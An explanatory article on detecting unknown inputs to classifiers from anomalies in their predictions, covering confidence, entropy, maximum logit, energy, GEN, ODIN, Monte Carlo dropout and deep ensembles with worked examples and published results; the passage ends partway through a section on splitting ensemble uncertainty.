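# Rejecting unknown inputs by anomalies in a model's predictions

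## Unknown inputs and the idea of catching them by unusual predictions

Rejection by predictive anomalies is a family of machine learning methods for detecting unknown inputs, which are inputs that belong to none of the classes in a classifier's training data. A classifier learns from labelled examples to assign every input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one class on a fixed list. In use, it may receive inputs that belong to none of these classes, but it still assigns each of them to one. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a digit classifier that labels a letter as one of the ten digits. The methods in this family look for anomalies in the classifier's output, such as a low probability for even the best class or repeated predictions that disagree, and treat these as signs that the input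 is unknown.

### How a classifier arrives at a label

An image classifier of the usual kind works in three steps. A long stack of layers first reduces the image to a list of numbers, the features, which keep whatever helped during training to tell the classes apart. A final layer multiplies the features φ by a table of learned weights W, so that z = Wφ, and this yields one raw score per known class. These raw scores are the logits. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities:

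pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The sum runs over the known classes, so the probabilities are all positive and add up to one. The predicted label is the class with the largest probability, and the classifier's "confidence" usually means that probability.

Suppose the classes are T-shirt, trousers and boot, and an image produces the logits 2, 1 and 0. Softmax takes their exponentials, 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and divides each by the total to give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Raising the first logit from 2 to 5 increases the confidence in T-shirt to 0.98. Lowering all three logits by ten leaves the probabilities unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. An image that matches every class badly can therefore get the same probabilities as one that matches T-shirt rather well.

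This calculation cannot give the answer "none of these", because each output stands for a known class and the probabilities of the known classes add up to one. The closest it can get to a refusal is an even split, a third each in the example, and even splits are rare. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute this to the exponential, which grows so fast that a small addition to one logit can change the output considerably. When they fed random noise into a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%.

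In *A Wholistic View of Continual Learning with Deep Neural Networks*, Mundt, Hong and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell items of clothing apart and gave it a picture of an owl. It labelled the owl a T-shirt with very high confidence. In a larger test, they gave handwritten digits and photographs of animals and vehicles to a network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing pictures. The network's confidence on these images overlapped heavily with its confidence on clothes.

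### Three kinds of input, three families of remedy

Mundt and colleagues sort a classifier's possible inputs into three kinds, using terms the field borrowed from a remark by Donald Rumsfeld, the former US defence secretary. Knowns come from the distribution of the training data, and the classifier labels them accurately and confidently. Known unknowns belong to no known class, and the classifier is not confident about them; developers may also have collected such inputs beforehand and marked them as negatives. Unknown unknowns, such as the owl for the clothing classifier, come from classes or sources that nobody explored, and the classifier's predictions for them are generally confident and false.

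These definitions mix where an input comes from with how the classifier responds to it. If an unknown unknown is defined as an input that gets a confident wrong label, then no method based on low confidence can catch one. How many unknown inputs get a confident prediction in practice is an open empirical question. Usage also varies; Bisgin and colleagues, for instance, use "known unknown" for the negative examples available in training.

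Mundt and colleagues distinguish three families of methods for handling unknown inputs, one of which relies on prior knowledge. Developers who can guess what unknown inputs will arrive collect examples of them, called negative examples, and train the network on these. They may give the network an extra output for them, known as a background or garbage class. Datasets of materials, for instance, often group the less important materials into a single class named "other". Alternatively, developers may train the network to assign an equal probability, 1/K, to each of K classes whenever it receives a negative example. But negative examples cover only the kinds of input that somebody thought of. When Bisgin and colleagues tested a range of methods on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, most did well on new pictures from the negative classes used in training but tended to do poorly on classes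 that first appeared in the test.

Meta-recognition methods instead model the region that the training examples occupy, often in feature space. The farther an input lies from that region, the more they discount the prediction, even when the softmax probability is high. Bendale and Boult (2015) introduced the best-known example, OpenMax, in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*. It lowers the probability of a class as the input's features get farther from the average features of that class.

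Mundt and colleagues named the remaining family "predictive anomalies". In its basic form, it uses only a model's predictions and needs neither examples of unknown inputs nor a separate model of where the training data lie. It assumes that a model predicts accurately and confidently on data like its training data, including new examples of the same classes, and gives highly uncertain output everywhere else. If this held, a threshold on uncertainty would identify every unknown input, but Mundt and colleagues doubt that it does. The assumption fails if a classifier is uncertain about ordinary members of its own classes, which causes good inputs to be rejected, or confident about unknown inputs, which causes them to be accepted, as happened with the owl.

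Researchers differ slightly on which methods belong to this family. Mundt and colleagues also include some methods that rebuild the input with a generative model and look for a poor match between the copy and the original. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) puts such methods in a separate category, which seems better because the anomaly is in a reconstruction rather than in a prediction about classes.

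### Four tasks that are easy to confuse

Several research communities work on neighbouring problems and have borrowed each other's methods and names. Yang and colleagues wrote their survey partly to clear up the resulting confusion. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) had the same aim in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*. The differences between the tasks are clearest on single inputs, so here is what each task would require of a system built around the clothing classifier.

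| Picture | Open set recognition | Out-of-distribution detection | Anomaly detection | Classification with a reject option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary T-shirt | Label it "T-shirt" | Accept | Normal | Label it "T-shirt" |
| Owl | Reject | Reject | Anomalous | Reject |
| Pencil sketch of a T-shirt | Label it "T-shirt" | Usually accept | Anomalous, if the task concerns appearance | Reject only if the label is likely to be wrong |
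| Garment halfway between T-shirt and shirt | Label it as best one can | Accept | Normal | Reject, if the label is likely to be wrong |

In open set recognition, a model must correctly label inputs from the known classes and reject inputs from all other classes. Salehi and colleagues describe the usual experiment, in which researchers train a model on K of a dataset's N classes and test it on all N.

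Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. The owl shows semantic shift, where the class is new, and the pencil sketch shows covariate shift, where the class is known but the appearance has changed. Most OOD research targets semantic shift, and Yang and colleagues conclude that such research addresses the same problem as open set recognition, though the two fields usually test their methods differently. They make an exception for high-risk work such as medical imaging, where a system may have good reason to refuse any image unlike its training data. They also note that the two fields differ in theory. Researchers in open set recognition discourage extra training data from outside the known classes, because the field's founders wanted a provable limit on open space risk, a measure of how much of the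 space far from all training examples the model labels as a known class.

Anomaly detection treats all normal data as one class, so the system does not have to tell different kinds of normal input apart, such as T-shirts and boots. Factory inspection is a typical use. Salehi and colleagues add that the training data may contain some unfiltered anomalies, whereas the other fields assume a clean training set.

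Classification with a reject option is the oldest of the four and goes back to papers by C. K. Chow in 1957 and 1970. It aims to avoid wrong labels, whatever their cause. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates two reasons to abstain. Ambiguity rejection applies when the classifier cannot recover the right label, typically because classes overlap, as with the garment halfway between T-shirt and shirt. Novelty rejection applies when the input is too unlike anything in the training set. Chow's rule, which rejects an input when the largest class probability falls below a threshold, is the best possible if the probabilities are the true ones. But a softmax output of 0.5 for T-shirt and 0.5 for shirt could come from either an ambiguous garment or an owl. Some systems can distinguish these cases. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry,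 Löfström and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-class classifier that outputs a set of plausible labels, where an empty set indicates novelty and a set with both labels indicates ambiguity.

A system can get better at one of these tasks while getting worse at another. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained the same network twice on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, once with the standard procedure and once with CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another. The CutMix version was better at detecting handwritten digits as foreign but worse at giving low confidence to its own mistakes on the known classes. They therefore use two scores, each with its own threshold, one to decide whether the input is foreign and the other to decide whether to trust the label.

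### The threshold rule, and how to measure it

Every method that relies on predictive anomalies computes a rejection score s(x) for each input x and compares it with a threshold τ. *Open Horizons* (2025), which tests open set recognition with six known classes, writes the rule in this form:

- if s(x) ≤ τ, output the class with the largest logit;
- if s(x) > τ, output "unknown".

A high score s means an unusual input, and an input is rejected if its score exceeds a threshold τ. The simplest score is one minus the confidence, and the rule then rejects any input whose confidence falls below t = 1 − τ. The methods differ in the score they use. All of them face the trade-off that Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues describe for the confidence rule, where a stricter cut-off should leave fewer errors among the accepted inputs but rejects more inputs.

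Comparing two scores at a single threshold would be unfair to one or the other, so researchers rely on summary measures. Two dominate the literature, and ten inputs are enough to show how they work. Suppose the clothing classifier receives six garments and four strangers, with these confidences:

| | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Known inputs (garments) | 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 |
| Unknown inputs | 0.96 (owl), 0.70 (digit), 0.55 (ship), 0.40 (noise) |

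With a cut-off of 0.75, the system keeps five of the six garments and wrongly accepts only the owl. Rejecting the owl requires a cut-off above 0.96, which also rejects four of the garments.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score separates known from unknown inputs without requiring a choice of cut-off. The curve plots the share of known inputs accepted against the share of unknown inputs accepted as the cut-off varies. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen known input scores as more familiar than a randomly chosen unknown one, so it can be computed by counting pairs. The six garments and four unknown inputs make 24 pairs. Two garments have higher confidence than the owl, five have higher confidence than the digit, and all six have higher confidence than the ship and the noise. The garment therefore scores higher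 in 19 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.79. Perfect separation would give 1, and random guessing 0.5.

FPR95 is the share of unknown inputs that the system accepts when the cut-off is set to accept 95% of known inputs, so lower values are better. (FPR stands for false positive rate, where a positive is an accepted input.) With only six garments, accepting at least 95% means accepting all six, so the cut-off drops to 0.60. The system then also accepts the owl and the digit, which makes FPR95 50%. The measure is sensitive to the least typical known inputs. If the last garment had a confidence of 0.35 instead of 0.60, AUROC would fall only from 0.79 to 0.71, but FPR95 would rise to 100%.

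AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every confidence in the table would leave it at 0.79. Confidence can therefore help separate known from unknown inputs even when it is useless as a literal probability of being right. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier had an average confidence of 91% on random noise, but the AUROC for telling real digits from that noise was 0.90 because the confidence on real digits was usually higher still. When they gave photographs of scenes to a classifier trained on ten classes of animals and vehicles, the average confidence was 72% and the AUROC was 0.95.

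Neither measure reflects whether the model labels the accepted garments correctly, which open set recognition also requires. The measures also don't depend on how common unknown inputs are, so an FPR95 of 50% may be tolerable when one input in a thousand is unknown but disastrous when half are.

### The dispute

Researchers have disagreed for decades over whether an unusual prediction is a good enough sign of an unknown input. Mundt and colleagues trace the doubts to Matan and colleagues (1990). In *Learning and the Unknown*, Boult, Cruz and colleagues (2019) write that "uncertain is not unknown, and unknowns need not appear to be uncertain". Bendale and Boult had already found that a threshold on softmax probabilities helps somewhat, but they held that it does not meet the formal definition of open set recognition. Critics make two main arguments. One is that a method must limit the open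 space in which the model assigns known labels. The other is that training teaches a classifier which of its classes fits best, not whether any of them fits. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, add that classifiers confidently accept unknown inputs that resemble the known classes, and that stronger networks can make this worse. Defenders point to results such as those of Hendrycks and Gimpel, and to the possibility that better classifiers are also better at rejecting unknown inputs. *A Baseline Study and Benchmark for Few-Shot Open-Set Action Recognition* (2026) reports that a classifier of human actions in video, with no special mechanism for unknown inputs, was a strong competitor at rejecting them.

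## Scores computed from a single prediction

The simplest methods in this family use a single prediction from an ordinary trained classifier. They require no retraining, and most can be written in one line of code. Dropout and ensembles need more computation because they compare several predictions for the same input. Some single-prediction scores are computed from the softmax probabilities and others from the logits, and this choice largely determines which inputs a system rejects.

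### Confidence and entropy

The standard score is one minus the confidence, which the literature calls the maximum softmax probability (MSP):

s(x) = 1 − maxₖ pₖ

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the maximum softmax probability, the model's confidence in its top prediction, as a baseline because it tends to be lower for mistakes and unknown inputs than for correct predictions. This holds even though the confidence can be unreliable as a literal probability.

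Entropy uses all the probabilities instead of the largest alone:

H(x) = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest, at log K for K classes, when the probability is split evenly. The predictions (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same confidence, but their entropies are 0.69 and 1.04, so the second is more unusual by entropy. With only two known classes, confidence and entropy always rank inputs in the same order. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried the distance between the softmax output and an even split, which equals log K minus the entropy, and got results very similar to those from confidence alone.

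### The experiments of 2016

Earlier work on anomaly detection with deep classifiers often relied on low-quality or proprietary data, as Salehi and colleagues recount, so Hendrycks and Gimpel built their tests out of existing public datasets. They trained a classifier on one dataset, mixed its test examples with examples from another source, and measured how well confidence alone separated the two. Besides the digit and photograph tests described earlier, they covered text and speech:

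| Training data | Foreign inputs | AUROC | Average confidence on foreign inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Other handwritten characters | 0.96 | 86% |
| Handwritten digits | Letters in printed typefaces | 0.85 | 92% |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | Photographs of scenes | 0.91 | 56% |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | Product reviews | 0.95 | 62% |
| Posts from 15 newsgroups | Posts from 5 other newsgroups | 0.75 | 65% |
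| News stories on 40 subjects | Stories on 12 other subjects | 0.95 | 47% |
| Newspaper text, tagged by part of speech | Tweets | 0.80 | 81% |
| Newspaper text, tagged by part of speech | Blog posts | 0.61 | 93% |
| Recorded English speech | The same speech over background noise | 0.98 to 1.00 | 52% to 60% |
| Recorded English speech | Chinese speech | 0.85 | 64% |

Every result is better than chance, but the results vary widely. The worst is for blog posts, which resemble newspaper prose more than tweets do. The rows also cover different problems. Product reviews are still positive or negative, and words in tweets still belong to the usual parts of speech, so those tests measure whether confidence falls when familiar classes appear in an unfamiliar style. The newsgroup and news-subject tests hold out whole classes, so they are closer to open set recognition.

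A follow-up experiment on speech showed that confidence can reveal an unusual input only if the input disturbs the prediction. Hendrycks and Gimpel built a second, noise-tolerant speech recogniser, whose error rate was 29.7% on clean recordings and only 30.4% on noisy ones. The AUROC of its confidence averaged 0.80 across eight kinds of background noise and Chinese speech, because noise that hardly affected the classifier's accuracy also left its probabilities almost unchanged. An extra component, which they trained to recognise artificially noised recordings from the network's internal signals, reached 0.97 on the same tests.

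Confidence also falls for reasons unrelated to novelty. In the same study, it separated correct from incorrect predicted labels on known classes with an AUROC of 0.97 for digits, 0.93 for photographs in ten classes and 0.87 for photographs in a hundred classes.

### What softmax leaves out

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, because a constant c added to all of them cancels out of the fraction:

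exp(zₖ + c) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ + c) = exp(c) exp(zₖ) / (exp(c) Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)) = pₖ

So any score computed from the probabilities ignores the common level of the logits. Two scores that keep it are the maximum logit, maxₖ zₖ, and the negative energy, which is the logarithm of the summed exponentials, log Σₖ exp(zₖ). For both, a low value marks an input as unusual. Three invented inputs to a classifier with three classes show how much can depend on this:

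| Input | Logits | Confidence | Entropy | Maximum logit | Negative energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear known | 9, 4, 3 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 9 | 9.01 |
| Unfamiliar input | 3, −2, −3 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 3 | 3.01 |
| Ambiguous known | 5, 4.5, 1 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 5 | 5.49 |

Each logit of the unfamiliar input is six lower than the corresponding logit of the clear known, so the two have identical probabilities. A system that rejects inputs with a confidence below 0.8 keeps both of them and rejects only the ambiguous known, which belongs to one of its classes. A system that rejects inputs with a maximum logit below 4 keeps the two known inputs and rejects only the unfamiliar one. No confidence threshold could do this, since the clear known and the unfamiliar input have the same confidence.

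Unfamiliar inputs often produce low logits, as the example assumes, but an unknown input with logits of 9, 4 and 3 would pass both tests. A blurred photograph of a known object might also produce low logits and fail the second test.

Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, call the maximum logit and energy "magnitude aware" because they respond to the length of the feature vector, and contrast them with confidence. The contrast is slightly overstated because, since z = Wφ, doubling the features also doubles the gaps between the logits, which raises confidence too. Softmax entirely removes only a constant added to all the logits.

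### Maximum logit and energy

*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) proposes the maximum logit to address a problem that arises with many classes. Classes in small datasets look quite different from one another, but many of ImageNet's thousand classes look nearly identical. A classifier often spreads its probability over several of these similar classes, so its confidence is low because the exact class is hard to determine, not because the picture is unusual. Such a picture is like the ambiguous known input in the example, and a large dataset contains many of them. The maximum logit does not fall merely because another class also scores high.

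Confidence and the maximum logit performed almost equally on a classifier of small photographs in ten classes, with average AUROCs of 0.901 and 0.902. On a classifier of 365 kinds of scene, the average was 0.76 for confidence and 0.86 for the maximum logit. This average covers five kinds of unknown image, and the gain was largest on the artificial ones. AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.98 for computer-generated blobs, but only from 0.61 to 0.64 for photographs of scenes from 69 categories absent from training.

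The maximum logit also works directly with classifiers that have no softmax. In many datasets, a picture can have several correct labels, such as "dog" and "bicycle", so classifiers for such data give each class an independent probability instead of using a softmax. When Hendrycks and colleagues applied a softmax to the logits on one such dataset, they lost 19.6% in AUROC.

Energy comes from a different line of reasoning. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, borrowed it from energy-based models, which assign each input a number that is low for familiar data and high for everything else. They defined the energy of a classifier's input as

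E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

In an energy-based model, the probability density of an input is proportional to exp(−E(x)), so a high energy would mean a rare input. Energy and confidence are closely related, because taking the logarithm of the largest softmax probability gives

log maxₖ pₖ = maxₖ zₖ + E(x)

For familiar inputs the maximum logit tends to be high and the energy low, so the two terms on the right partly cancel. Liu and colleagues think this is why confidence separates familiar from unknown inputs poorly. In their example, a network trained on ten classes of animals and vehicles had a confidence of 1.0 on an image from one of those classes and 0.99 on a photograph of a house number, but the negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11.

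The same equation shows that the negative energy equals the maximum logit minus the logarithm of the confidence. If two inputs have the same maximum logit, energy therefore ranks the one with lower confidence as more familiar, because its other logits are higher overall. The negative energy exceeds the maximum logit by at most log K, which is 1.1 for three classes and 6.9 for a thousand.

Energy is only loosely linked to probability density. The usual training loss depends on the logits only through softmax, so adding a constant to all the logits of an input changes the energy but not the loss. The density is therefore an interpretation of the network rather than a quantity that training fits, and the case for using energy has to rest on experiments.

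In their original experiments, Liu and colleagues tested a ten-class network against six foreign datasets. Replacing confidence with energy cut the average FPR95 from 51% to 33%, with no settings to tune. The average AUROC rose only from 0.91 to 0.92, and it fell on two of the six datasets, house numbers and pictures of textures. The improvement was thus much larger at the strict cut-off that FPR95 uses than over the whole range of cut-offs. A version that retrains the network on negative examples lowered the average FPR95 to 3%, but it cannot be used on a finished classifier as is.

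### Generalized entropy

Access to the logits is not always possible. A commercial service may return only probabilities and keep its network and training data private. Liu, Lochman and Zach (2023), in *GEN*, set out to get as much as possible from the probabilities alone. Their generalized entropy score is

G(x) = Σ pₖ^γ (1 − pₖ)^γ

where the sum runs over the M most probable classes and γ is a number between 0 and 1. They settled on γ = 0.1 and, for a thousand classes, M = 100.

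The small exponent makes the score sensitive to slight departures from certainty. Suppose there are two classes and the confidence rises from 0.999 to 0.9999. Ordinary entropy falls from 1.1% of its maximum to 0.1%, while GEN falls from 58% of its maximum to 46%. The rationale is that classifiers are trained towards complete certainty on known inputs, so even small deviations carry information.

This sensitivity also lets very improbable classes add noise to the score. With γ = 0.1, a class with a probability of one in a million still adds 0.25 to the sum, while a class with a probability of one half adds 0.87. In a classifier with a thousand classes, hundreds of tiny, essentially random probabilities could outweigh the few that matter, so the sum includes only the M largest probabilities.

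GEN cannot recover the information that softmax removes. It gives 1.78 for both the clear known and the unfamiliar input of the example, and 2.37 for the ambiguous known, so it makes the same mistake as confidence. It nevertheless did well in tests by Liu, Lochman and Zach, who proposed it. Its AUROC, averaged over four ImageNet classifiers and four foreign datasets, was 0.86, against 0.83 for ordinary entropy, 0.81 for confidence and 0.79 for energy. Liu, Lochman and Zach acknowledge that the field's usual practice of evaluating directly on the test datasets does not suit real applications, so they also tried GEN on two further collections of scenes. It again did better than the other scores that need no training data.

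### ODIN

ODIN, short for "out-of-distribution detector for neural networks", changes the prediction before computing the score. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, designed it for networks that are already trained. It works as follows:

1. Run the image x through the network, divide all logits by a large number T, the temperature, and apply softmax. Call the largest resulting probability S(x; T).
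2. Compute how S would respond to a small change in each pixel value, and move every value by a tiny amount ε in the direction that raises S. The new image is x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log S(x; T)).
3. Run x̃ through the network, again with temperature T, and reject the input if S(x̃; T) falls below the threshold. If the system accepts the input, it takes the label from the original image.

The temperature matters because known classes resemble one another. Liang and colleagues describe a picture of a dog for which the network's output for "dog" was close to its output for "cat" but far above those for vehicles. A foreign image had one high output and roughly equal values for the rest. Suppose the dog's logits for dog, cat and truck are 10, 8 and 0, and the foreign image's are 6, 3 and 3. Ordinary softmax gives the foreign image a higher confidence than the dog, 0.91 against 0.88. With T = 1000,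 the dog gets 0.3347 and the foreign image 0.3340. Both values are close to an even split, but the dog's is now higher, so a threshold between them can accept the dog and reject the foreign image.

Liang and colleagues explain this by expanding the softmax formula for large T. At large T, the score depends almost entirely on the average gap between the largest logit and the others, which is 6 for the dog and 3 for the foreign image. A single logit close to the largest, such as the cat's, no longer dominates the score. Liang and colleagues found little further benefit from raising T above about 100.

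That average gap equals the largest logit minus the mean of all the logits, up to a constant factor. A high temperature therefore brings ODIN close to the maximum logit if the mean logit is about the same for every input. In the three-input example, the means differ. The clear known input and the unfamiliar input both have an average gap of 5.5, so no temperature can separate them, and any difference would have to come from the second step.

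ODIN's second step changes each pixel value slightly, by an amount ε, to raise the probability of the label the network already prefers. Attacks that fool a classifier make similar changes to lower the probability of the correct label. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, so many tiny gains add up. The logarithm of S grows by approximately ε times the steepness of the network's response, summed over all these numbers. Liang and colleagues observed that this steepness tends to be greater for known images than for unknown ones, even when both start from the same score, so the step widens the gap between them. If ε is too large, the approximation breaks down and detection gets worse.

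The main experiments on ODIN used two types of network, DenseNet and Wide ResNet, trained on collections of small photographs with ten and a hundred classes. At the 95% cut-off, the ten-class DenseNet wrongly accepted 34.7% of cropped images from another photograph collection, Tiny ImageNet, with plain confidence and 4.3% with ODIN. The hundred-class DenseNet accepted 95.4% of random-noise images with plain confidence and 0.2% with ODIN. Gains were smaller on a Wide ResNet, where the FPR95 on the same cropped images fell from 38.9% to 23.4%.

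They also trained a DenseNet on 80 of the hundred classes and tested it on the remaining 20, which come from the same collection and look much like the rest. ODIN lowered FPR95 only from 84.1% to 81.1% on these classes, but from 72.9% to 22.7% on cropped Tiny ImageNet pictures with the same network. Its large improvements are therefore little evidence of how well it detects new classes that resemble the known ones.

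Even the large improvements are somewhat optimistic, because the method was tuned on images from the same foreign datasets it was tested on. For each dataset, Liang and colleagues used 1,000 images to choose among ten temperatures and 21 values of ε, then tested on the rest. A deployed system would seldom have such examples. Liang and colleagues report that the choice of tuning data appeared to matter little, but Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues left methods tuned on the test anomalies out of their comparison. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) chooses ε without any foreign images and has the network learn a quantity that acts as the temperature.

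ODIN is also the most expensive of these scores to run:

| Score | What it needs from the classifier | Computation per input | Settings to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, entropy | Probabilities | The ordinary prediction | None |
| GEN | Probabilities | The ordinary prediction and a sort | γ and M |
| Maximum logit, energy | Logits | The ordinary prediction | None |
| ODIN | Logits and gradients | Two forward passes and one backward pass | T and ε |

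### Old baselines and new variants

Researchers still commonly use these scores as baselines. *VOLTA* (Ray and Srivastava, 2026) describes confidence as a continuing reference point and includes energy among the ten methods in its benchmark. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning* (Gupta, Balia and colleagues, 2025) studies classifiers that keep learning new classes, and lists confidence, entropy, maximum logit, energy and ODIN among its supported methods. Hendrycks and Gimpel encouraged this use by advising later researchers to compare new methods with the confidence of their own classifiers rather than with the published numbers, a comparison that takes no extra work.

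Researchers also use the old scores to judge new ways of training. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) introduces a new training loss and uses entropy to test how well the resulting ten-class network detects house numbers as unknown inputs. AUROC was 0.95 with the new loss and 0.88 with the standard one. With the standard loss, AUROC also varied with the random start of training (standard deviation 0.03), because some runs produced networks that labelled house numbers with high confidence.

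Researchers keep proposing new scores largely because no existing one works well everywhere. In the *GEN* experiments, energy had a higher AUROC than confidence on one ImageNet classifier (0.95 against 0.89) but a lower one on another (0.73 against 0.79). Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic (2024), in *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, cite such failures to transfer between network designs as a reason for their method, which rescales the logits. Changing the subject of the images can reduce performance more than changing the network. Wisell and Sekeh (2026), in *SABRE*, applied several scores to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Confidence had an AUROC of 0.88 and energy 0.99 at telling everyday images from photographs of plants and animals, but on images of colorectal tissue they had 0.30 and 0.44. Both values are below 0.5, which means the scores tended to rank unknown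 tissue types as more familiar than known ones.

The formulas are also easy to modify. Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, call the maximum logit the simplest and most powerful method, then add information from other high logits, the number of which depends on the model. They report an FPR95 6.73% lower than with the maximum logit alone. Entropy also has many variants. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) compares methods that include ordinary entropy, Rényi entropy, guessing entropy, collision entropy (−log Σₖ pₖ²) and GEN. These entropies and GEN all use the same probabilities, so none can distinguish the first two inputs of the example.

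Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AOE* that a better formula is not enough, because scores such as confidence and energy are limited by the network's fixed parameters. They instead retrain the network on negative examples, with target probabilities that keep some of the resemblance between a foreign object and the known classes, so that a school bus stays closer to "truck" than to "cat".

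## Scores computed from variation across predictions

Confidence, energy and the other single-prediction scores depend on one set of weights. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, argue that a model can be uncertain even when its softmax output is high. Many sets of weights fit the training examples about equally well but may produce quite different outputs far from those examples. A single network has only one of these sets, and it may give a class a probability of 1 for an input unlike anything in its training data. The methods in this section collect several predictions for the same input and treat variation among them as the anomaly.

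Suppose a classifier with two classes, T-shirt and boot, receives an unfamiliar picture, and its logit for T-shirt is 6 higher than its logit for boot, which gives a confidence of 0.998. Now suppose three slightly different versions of the network produce gaps of 14, 6 and −2, which also average 6. Their probabilities for T-shirt are 1.00, 0.998 and 0.12, which average 0.71. With a threshold of 0.8, the classifier would accept the picture using the single prediction but reject it using the averaged one.

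### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that sets randomly chosen values inside a network to zero, with a new random choice for each example. It keeps the network from fitting its training data too closely, and developers normally switch it off once training is over. Gal and Ghahramani leave it on:

1. Run the input through the trained network T times, each time with a new random choice of values to set to zero.
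2. Average the T softmax outputs and take the class with the highest average as the label.
3. Compute a rejection score from the results, such as the entropy of the average or the share of runs that disagree with the most common label.

This works on any network that developers trained with dropout, without retraining. Ten runs can already give a reasonable estimate.

Gal and Ghahramani gave a digit classifier twelve images of the same handwritten 1, each rotated further than the last. It classified the first five as a 1, the next two as a 5 and the last five as a 7. For the middle images, a single run could give the digit 5 a probability close to 1, but over 100 runs that probability ranged from almost 0 to almost 1. Gal and Ghahramani suggest that a system should pass such images to a person. The rotated images are an example of covariate shift rather than of a new class.

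Gal and Ghahramani also prove that training with dropout approximates Bayesian inference, which uses a probability distribution over a model's possible weights instead of a single set. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell doubt this interpretation when the dropout rate is fixed in advance, because the rate determines how much the predictions vary, and any sensible approximation to the Bayesian answer should depend on the training data. They find it more plausible that the repeated runs act as predictions from many overlapping networks, which led them to try separate networks.

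### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, train several networks, five by default, on the same data. Each network starts from different random weights and sees the examples in a different order. The ensemble's prediction is the average of their probabilities:

p̄ = (1/M) Σₘ pₘ

Here M is the number of networks and pₘ is the prediction of network m. An older method trains each network on a random sample of the data, drawn with replacement, to make the networks differ more. Such a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and training on these samples made the results worse. Random starting weights and shuffling the data produced enough variety.

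To test ensembles on unknown classes, they trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on letters. The entropy of the averaged prediction rose as they added networks, much faster than it did with additional dropout runs. Monte Carlo dropout still gave some letters an entropy near zero, which means it confidently assigned them a wrong label. The same pattern appeared when they trained on house numbers and tested on photographs of animals and vehicles. Ensembles also classified ImageNet more accurately, with the error rate falling from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten.

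The networks agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. Separately trained networks learn the same digits from the same examples, so they are all likely to give the same wrong label to an unknown input that closely resembles a known class.

### Separating ambiguity from lack of data

When a model splits its probability evenly between classes for both an ambiguous garment and an owl, comparing several predictions for each input offers a way to tell them apart by separating two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is ambiguity in the data themselves, which remains however many examples one collects. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data. Critics object to using it as a sign of unknown classes because it shrinks as more data arrive.

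The entropy of an ensemble's averaged prediction splits exactly into two parts:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + (1/M) Σₘ KL(pₘ ‖ p̄)

The first part is the average entropy of the individual predictions, which researchers commonly interpret as aleatoric uncertainty. The second part measures disagreement and is used to estimate epistemic uncertainty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ), which is zero when the two predictions are identical and grows as they move apart. The equation can be checked by writing the logarithm of the fraction as a difference, which turns each divergence into −H(pₘ) − Σₖ pₘₖ log p̄ₖ, where pₘₖ is network m's probability for class k. Averaged over the networks, the last term equals H(p̄), and the −H(pₘ) terms cancel the first part.

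Four pairs of predictions show how the split works. Each cell in the first two columns gives the probability of T-shirt followed by that of shirt:

| Network 1 | Network 2 | Total entropy | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

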